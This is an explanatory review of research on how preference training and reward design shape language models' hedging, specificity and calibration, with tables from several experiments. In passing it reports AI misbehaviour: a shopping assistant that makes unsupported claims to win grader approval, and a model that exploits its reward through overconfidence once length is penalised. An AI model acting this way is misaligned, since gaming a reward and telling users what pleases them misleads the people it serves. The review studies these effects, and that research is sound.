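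RLHF has also made models more honest in some settings. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) used a game like the one in Sumers and colleagues' simulations, in which a true message can be unhelpful and a false one helpful. In both pairs of models it compared, the version trained with RLHF was more honest and more helpful than the version without it. Prompting models to reason step by step made them put more weight on helpfulness, and often less on honesty. The models chose from ready-made messages, so the experiment tested truthfulness but not whether RLHF changed how they hedge.

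### An image-describing model that hedges more

Preference training had nearly the opposite effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) trained it with DPO on answers rated by GPT-4V, an AI judge with access to the images. They then counted hedges such as "appears to be" and "possibly" on three tests of whether models describe things that aren't in the image.

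| Test | Answers with a hedge | Total hedges |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79% → 98% | 1,413 → 3,075 |
| Object HalBench | 77% → 100% | 441 → 1,046 |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% → 55% | 20 → 142 |

Some of the counted words, such as "slightly" and "relatively", soften a description without expressing doubt. Without those two words, the total still rises by a factor of 2.2. The counts are totals rather than rates per word, so longer answers might account for part of the increase.

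The judge's ratings slightly favored hedged answers. Among pairs of similar length, 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected answers contained at least one hedge. If hedges occurred independently in the two answers, the hedged answer would win about 55% of the pairs in which only one answer hedged.

By the same arithmetic, a 55% preference for hedged answers multiplies the odds of hedging by about 8 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Starting from the untrained model's rates, this predicts that 97%, 96% and 50% of answers will be hedged, close to the observed 98%, 100% and 55%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since real training stops short of the optimum and hedged answers may have won for other reasons. Still, the calculation shows that the judge's preference didn't have to be strong to produce the change.

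The researchers tested more directly whether judges reward cautious wording. They took 96 answers from the untrained model, hedged the claims, and added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image" and a closing sentence of filler. Three newer judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the edited answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average than the originals. Each also flagged one to three fewer answers as containing something that wasn't in the image. The three edits were always made together, so the opening or the filler may have raised the scores more than the hedges did.

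The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedges that openly admitted doubt. Graders may reward a hedge like "There appears to be a dog" because it sounds more like careful observation.

The model added hedges without cutting content. On AMBER, the share of an image's objects that the model mentioned rose from 51.8% to 54.3%, and the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 7.7% to 5.8%. This is another case in which content and certainty changed separately, although mentioning more objects isn't the same as describing each one more specifically. These figures also don't show whether the model hedged about the objects it was most likely to get wrong.

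### A model that flags fewer of its own errors

A model can also express doubt by rejecting its own answer when asked to check it. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school math problems and then check each answer, giving a verdict of PASS or FAIL. They used DPO to train one copy to prefer correct solutions and another to prefer correct verdicts.

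| | Untrained | Trained on solutions | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
| Right answers flagged | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |

Both kinds of training made the model less likely to flag its errors. The untrained model flagged 40 of its 59 errors, the copy trained on solutions flagged 21 of 47, and the copy trained on verdicts flagged 19 of 41. Nikazad and Ramanujan interpret this as greater confidence. The samples of errors are small because the models got most problems right, so by a rough calculation, the true drop for each trained copy could be anywhere from a few percentage points to about 40.

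Flagging less often isn't the same as getting worse at spotting errors. Signal-detection theory separates the two with a measure of how well a checker tells wrong answers from right ones:

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers flagged}) - z(\text{share of right answers flagged})$$

The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. The result is 1.57 for the untrained model, 1.14 after training on solutions and 1.62 after training on verdicts. The copy trained on verdicts was therefore about as good as the untrained model at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it needed more evidence to answer FAIL, possibly because PASS was the correct verdict for most answers in its training data.

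The copy trained on solutions seems to have become somewhat worse at checking. But it solved more problems, and its remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

### Why the results differ

The preferences in these experiments came from different graders, who could check different things.

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | What it could check | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | AI model playing a shopper | Prices, but not features | More unsupported claims |
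| Long passages | Reward models fitted to human choices | Not the correct answer | More convincing wrong answers |
| Images | AI judge | The image | More hedges |
| Mathematics | Known correct answers | Correctness | Fewer errors flagged |

The shopping and image experiments both used an AI grader, so the contrast between their results doesn't come from a difference between human and AI grading. The training method doesn't explain it either, since shoppers also fared badly with an assistant trained by DPO. The models were of similar size.

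A better explanation is that the graders differed in what they could check. The simulated shopper could never catch a false claim about a feature, so the assistant had no penalty to reduce by admitting doubt. GPT-4V could compare each description with the image. Both results fit the invented checking example, in which hedging helps only if graders catch enough errors. The experiment with long passages also fits, because a reward model that can't identify the correct answer can favor an answer for being well argued.

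The mathematics result fits less well. Checking was perfect there, yet the model expressed less doubt about its errors. But training on solutions rewarded the model only for solving the problem, not for admitting an error. Training on verdicts did reward admitting errors, and the model still flagged fewer of them. A grader who can check everything may reduce false claims without making a model more willing to admit doubt.

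The tasks also differed in what the user wanted to hear, which could matter as much as whether the user could check the answer. A shopper hopes to hear "yes", whereas someone who asks for a description of an image usually has no preferred answer. The assistant in the shop could therefore please the grader by being positive, even if the grader didn't particularly like confidence. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the shop and the shopper the same and change only whether the shopper could see the features.

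Part of the contradiction comes from what each group measured. Weasel words also became more common in the shopping experiment, so a count of hedging words might have risen in both. But the shopping researchers knew which features the assistant had no information about, and could see that its answers no longer disclosed those gaps. The image researchers counted hedges without matching them to errors, so the image model may have learned either to mark its doubtful claims or to write "appears to be" about everything. Nearly every answer on two of the tests was hedged, which makes the second more likely, since a hedge in every answer can't help a reader tell which answers to doubt.

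### What released models do

Assistants that people use have had much more training than these small models, and they differ widely in how they handle uncertainty. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The table gives results from the firm's AA-Omniscience test. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", and the other three come from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

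| Model | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a high rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4. Its rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Another model that answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54 has a rate of 6 out of 60, or 10%, with the same number of wrong answers. The rate also doesn't measure hedging, since a model could lower it by declining more questions without adding "I think" to any answer.

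Released models also hedge more on some political positions than on others. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models from nine developers to write for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. An AI judge rated each text's hedging from 1 to 5. Texts arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher on average than texts arguing for it. This held in every language and in every model, with differences ranging from 0.11 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Aya Expanse 32B.

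The positions included "environmental policies", "gender policies" and "migration flows". Arguing for one side doesn't require uncertainty, so this hedging probably reflects discomfort with the assignment more than doubt about facts. The judge also counted opposing arguments as hedging, so a text could score high without using words like "possibly". Three AI judges agreed fairly well on the scores, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73, but no people checked them.

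Developers' written rules may influence these habits. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people were less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer, so training only on such ratings would work against that ranking. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

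Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should generally avoid being deliberately vague. The second requirement concerns the content of an answer as well as its tone.

### Why released models can't isolate preference training

A difference between two released assistants could come from almost any part of their development. They start from different models and go through several training stages, and developers rarely publish the intermediate versions. Written rules can shape the example answers, the graders' instructions and the final prompts. Amayuelas and colleagues couldn't find the source of the political hedging because the training data aren't public. Even with LLaMA-2, an open model, Zhou and colleagues could only compare versions from before and after two training stages combined.

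Stages other than preference training can change how much an assistant qualifies its answers. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model on 519 example answers in a short, conversational style. The typical answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. On questions about investments, the model became about 22 percentage points less likely to include warnings such as the risk of losing money, although nothing in the training concerned warnings. Most of the drop came from the shorter length, since the original model also left out many warnings when Han limited it to short answers. Han notes that the records are not enough to fully confirm which version of the model produced each set of investment answers.

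The same training also changed how often the model gave a definite answer to questions about social groups that provided too little information, where the correct response was "unknown". Training on the short answers raised the rate of definite answers slightly, by 0.8 points on average, while training on the original long answers to the same prompts lowered it by 1.5 points. No grader had compared any answers at this stage, so a before-and-after comparison that included this stage could wrongly attribute the change to preference training.

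Prompts also affect how much a model hedges or asserts, even when its training stays the same. In tests of released models for *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues asked assistants to serve both a user and an institution with competing interests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use of weasel words rose by 13.9 points, and its unverified claims rose by 26.7. Most of the models used fewer weasel words when prompted to reason before answering, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more.

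## What happens when the reward is changed

Training copies of one model with different rewards is a better test than comparing released assistants. If the reward determines how specific and how certain answers are, changing it should shift both in a direction we can predict.

### Rewarding accuracy alone

An obvious reward for accuracy is the share of an answer's claims that are true, $F/T$, where $F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ the total number. Dropping doubtful claims raises this share, as in the earlier museum example, but so can dropping claims that are almost certainly true. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure of one fact about the museum and 95% sure of nine others. Stating only the first gives an expected score of 0.99, while stating all ten gives 0.954. The shorter answer scores higher but leaves out, on average, more than eight true claims. This reward also favors "the twentieth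 century" over "1923", because the vaguer claim is more likely to be true.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that rewarding factuality alone made answers much shorter and less detailed in both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a similar tendency in training meant to reduce invented facts.

To counter it, the Learning to Reason researchers added rewards for detail and relevance:

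$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu W$$

$W$ is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate over the starting model |
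|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy, detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the second row, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 with no reward for detail, which seems to contradict the warning about short answers. The likely reason is the "+1" in the denominator, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer whose claims are all true scores 0.5 if it makes one claim, 0.91 if it makes ten and 0.98 if it makes fifty, so the accuracy term already rewards longer answers. In an earlier stage of the same project, without the "+1", the researchers fine-tuned the model on whichever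 of ten sampled answers had the largest share of true claims, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Counting claims doesn't keep answers specific, because a model can raise the count with broad, safe statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version of the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail but not relevance made this worse. The model added general statements that were true but barely relevant, and its win rate fell to 36.9%.

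A larger reward for detail also makes riskier claims worthwhile. For an answer with 30 true claims out of 40, the accuracy term favors adding a claim only if it has at least a 73% chance of being true. With $\lambda=0.1$ the threshold falls to 65%. As this predicts, unsupported claims rose from 10.8 per answer in the fourth row to 17.0 in the last. The researchers checked all results automatically, including the win rates, and had no people verify them.

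### Rewarding detail alone

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested what happens when the reward does not depend on truth. For each of 4,000 prompts, language models wrote a checklist of points a good answer should cover. One copy of the assistant earned its reward by covering the checklist, whether or not its claims had support. Another earned a reward of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. A third earned a weighted sum of the two, plus a small reward for relevance.

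In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-4B and the second is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21% / 21% | 0.46 / 0.36 | 16.0 / 19.4 |
| Support only | 41% / 51% | 0.33 / 0.16 | 11.7 / 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 10% / 15% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 36.0 / 34.5 |
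| Both, plus relevance | 27% / 38% | 0.50 / 0.46 | 24.9 / 17.8 |

Both models moved in the expected directions. With the support-only reward, the Llama model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps.

The drop from 21% to 10% for Qwen exaggerates how much the checklist reward encouraged it to invent claims, though. A single unsupported sentence disqualifies an answer, so longer answers fail more often even if each claim is as reliable as before. If errors were independent, a 21% pass rate with 16 claims would imply that each claim had about a 91% chance of being supported. At that rate, an answer with 36 claims would pass only 3% of the time. The model apparently added unsupported claims along with many supported ones, without becoming less reliable per claim. Wang and colleagues also found that support for individual claims changed much less than the other measures.

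The same rough calculation suggests that a little over half of Qwen's improvement under the support-only reward came from making fewer claims. Qwen also became more cautious on tasks where caution had no use. On creative-writing prompts, its win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 21% to 11% with the support-only reward and rose to 38% with the checklist reward.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

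Dropping a doubtful claim wastes information if a vaguer version of it is probably true. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, use a model's disagreements with itself to decide how vague an answer should be. With invented numbers, the museum question would go through these steps:

1. The assistant answers the question 100 times. Forty answers say 1923, 40 name other years in the 1920s, 17 name other years in the first half of the century, and 3 name later years.
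2. A second language model groups answers that mean the same thing. The largest group, 1923, becomes the starting answer.
3. The second model adds the groups closest in meaning, a few at a time. The set grows from 1923 to the 1920s, then to the first half of the century.
4. For each set, it writes a claim that covers the answers inside the set and excludes those outside: "It opened in 1923", "It opened in the 1920s", "It opened in the first half of the twentieth century".
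5. The developer uses questions with known answers to decide what share of the 100 answers a claim must cover.

The last step is necessary because a model can repeat the same wrong answer many times. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with known answers, claims covering 40% of the sampled answers are right 30% of the time, and claims covering 80% are right 55% of the time. A developer who wants at least half of all answers to be right would set the threshold at 80% coverage, and the assistant would answer "the 1920s". A statistical test guards against choosing a threshold that did well by luck. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to any single answer.

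Jiang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models. Accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. Llama scored higher than the 38.2% GPT-4o had achieved with exact answers, but the comparison favors Llama because the grading no longer penalized vaguer answers and GPT-4o had written the vaguer claims.

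Asking the model directly to be less specific worked poorly. It often replaced a name with "someone", regardless of how confident it was. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained it on the rewritten claims. One version used DPO, with the rewrite at the requested level of confidence as the preferred answer. The trained versions followed the requested level better than the untrained model did. They kept July 4, 1776 as the founding date of the United States at every level, but changed a claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 to say only that he was born "in the year 1994". At a higher confidence level, the claim became that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is unlikely to be wrong but gives no useful information.

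This is fairly direct evidence that training can make specificity depend on confidence. It doesn't isolate the effect of preferences, since a version trained only on example rewrites improved too.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) extends the idea to long answers with a method called selective abstraction. The model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, drops the claim if none qualifies, and turns the remaining claims back into prose.

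To measure how much information survives, they score each claim by how many things it could describe:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log n_{\text{claim}}}{\log n_{\text{all}}}$$

For example, Wikidata, an open database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Ellinger and Groh score dates with the same formula, counting days instead of people.

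Goren and colleagues compared abstraction with deleting doubtful claims in five models. Their score combines the share of unsupported claims at different levels of retained information, so lower is better. On average, abstraction scored 21% lower than deletion on biographies and 13% lower on other topics. The largest improvement was for GPT-5.2 on biographies, from 11.6 to 7.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them. Abstraction's advantage shrank to 7% and 8% when it was compared with letting the models revise each doubtful claim freely, without first writing a series of versions.

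Human and AI judges generally preferred the abstracted answers to the originals, although the strength of the preference varied by model. Graders may therefore accept less specific answers when the lost detail was unreliable. The method leaves a wrong date in place if the model's confidence in it is above the threshold.

*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents factuality-controlled generation, which lets a user request what percentage of the facts in an answer should be correct. To make training examples, the researchers had Mistral 7B write biographies and GPT-4 split them into facts. They then asked Mistral whether each fact was true and used the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence. They removed the least certain facts until the rest reached the target, had GPT-4 merge the remaining facts into prose, and fine-tuned Mistral on the results. The table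 gives the share of new biographies that met each target.

| Correct facts requested | No request | Request without training | Request after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The trained model still missed its target most of the time. A user who wanted 90% of the facts to be right would have done better to ask for 100%, because at least 23.6% of the biographies written for the 100% target also met the 90% target. But the average share of correct facts rose with the percentage requested, which it hadn't done before training.

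Unlike the other two methods, this one removes facts without offering vaguer versions. Asked about the museum, a model using this method would have to give "1923" or leave out the date, even if it was almost certain of the decade.

### Rewarding wording that matches reliability

Other methods keep the claim and change how certain it sounds. Two projects from 2024 did this by scoring answers on how they affected a listener. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Neil Band and colleagues rewarded long answers that helped a simulated reader make well-calibrated forecasts on related questions. LACIE, a method by Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, used DPO with a second model as the listener. The preferred answers were correct answers that the listener accepted and incorrect answers that it rejected.

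A simple version of such a reward gives 1 point when a listener accepts a right answer and subtracts 1 when the listener accepts a wrong one. If $a$ is the chance that the listener accepts the answer and $c$ is the chance that it is right, the expected score is $a(2c-1)$. In the trivia game with the AI agent Marvin, people relied on plain answers about 86% of the time and on answers hedged with "I think it's" 44% of the time. The hedged answer therefore scores higher when it has a 40% chance of being right (−0.09 against −0.17), and the plain answer scores higher at 90% (0.69 against 0.35). The reward favors whichever wording leads the listener to the better decision. Using it requires someone to know the right answers during training.

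Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, do without the listener and reward the stated confidence directly. A model that states confidence $p$ earns $2p-p^2$ if it is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is $c$, the expected reward is

$$c(2p-p^2) - (1-c)p^2 = 2cp - p^2$$

which is highest at $p=c$. The model does best by reporting its true chance, whereas Leng and colleagues' adjustment to the reward favored the extremes. Training with this reward cut a small Llama model's average stated confidence from 87% to 40%, while its accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 89% of its wrong answers came with confidence above 0.7. Afterward, 4% did. The model's overconfidence was evidently not a fixed result of what it knew, because a different reward removed most of it.

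Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert an uncertainty marker into its reasoning whenever it doubted a fact. They tried two sets of rewards:

| Outcome | Earlier reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no marker | 5 | 5 |
| Right, with marker | 1 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, with marker | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no marker | −1 | −2 |

Under the earlier reward, an answer with chance $c$ of being right earns $c$ on average with the marker and $6c-1$ without it, so the marker raises the average reward only when $c$ is below 0.2. Under the final reward, the averages are $3.5c$ and $7c-2$, and the marker raises the average reward whenever $c$ is below about 0.57. The model should therefore use the marker much more often, and the share of answers with one did rise, from 40.0% to 57.5%. It rose from 61% to 76% among wrong answers and from 16% to about 36% among right answers.

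Accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.6%, but the extra caution may not be the cause. Guo and colleagues trained only one model with each reward and tested it on 1,100 questions, so chance could easily produce a two-point gap. The final reward also gives a larger bonus for correct answers than the earlier one, both with a marker (3.5 points instead of 1) and without (7 instead of 6). Both trained models were far more accurate than the untrained one, which scored 29.7%. A clearer drawback is that the marker appears in the reasoning, so a user who reads only the final answer would miss it.

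Developers can also correct hedges after the assistant has answered, without training it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. It then finds hedges that convey the corrected level in a list, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. Other language models, rather than people, judged how much confidence each hedge in the list conveys. Calibration improved by up to 58% on questions like those used for the correction. The method improves the wording of a doubtful "1923" but doesn't replace the year with the decade.

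### Judging an answer by its consequences

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the grader's judgment. In its simulated shop, the shopper buys a product and learns whether it has the required feature before choosing the better conversation. A false "yes" can still produce a sale, but the shopper no longer approves of it afterward. In the checking model, this raises the chance that the grader catches an error.

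Assistants trained this way helped users reach their goals more often than assistants trained on immediate judgements, and users rated them higher after learning the outcome. The shop and the underlying models were the same, so the difference most likely comes from what the graders knew. This supports the idea that the shopping assistant made false claims because it couldn't lose approval for them.

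This works only if the simulation includes the truth. The researchers had set the products' features themselves, so they could show the shopper what it had really bought. A simulated editor who prints the museum's opening year on a leaflet can't find out whether it is right unless the simulator has the correct year. Without it, an assistant could learn to give answers that match the simulator's errors.

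### Correcting one bias at a time

*Reward Bias Substitution* shows how correcting a reward for length can cause other problems. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with the reward model Skywork V2 Llama 8B, and subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each penalty. To measure confidence, they asked the models trivia questions and had them give a probability with each answer.

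| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a length penalty barely changed stated confidence, even though this reward model scores hedged answers lower. The largest penalty shortened answers, as intended, but also raised confidence and lowered accuracy on the trivia questions. The researchers conclude that the penalty led the model to exploit the reward through confidence instead of length.

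However, confidence changed little. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. That fall varied a lot between copies, and the 95% interval for accuracy at the largest penalty was 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment also didn't count hedges or measure specificity. It is good evidence that a length penalty can make a model more overconfident, but weaker evidence that the model learned to sound surer to make up for shorter answers.

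A length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedges add words. If "I think" takes two tokens, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens lowers the hedged museum answer's reward by 0.16 points. The researchers used a $\beta$ of 0.02, so by the formula for the RLHF optimum, the penalty alone would divide the odds of hedging by $e^{0.16/0.02}$, or about 3,000. A penalty of 4 would divide them by about 55, though real training stops far short of the optimum.

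A rule that penalizes only hedges, meant to stop evasive answers, could make an assistant either more overconfident or vaguer. In the checking model, the result depends on how often graders catch errors. Training a reward model to mark down vague answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their counterexamples, could also encourage made-up years unless something else in the reward penalizes errors.

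Tests of the reward model alone can miss these effects. Fein and colleagues' correction for hedging appears very successful when tested on fixed answers. Before the correction, hedging the right answer lowered the accuracy of their five reward models by 9 to 31 points. Afterward, it changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. But *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the assistant tends to give, and training changes those.

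For example, they re-examined an older length correction, which reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which compete during training, the correction left four newer reward models favoring shorter answers. In three of the four, this bias was stronger than their original length bias.

The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend training an assistant on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring features that the correction didn't target. For a penalty on hedges or length, those features should include accuracy, stated confidence and specificity.
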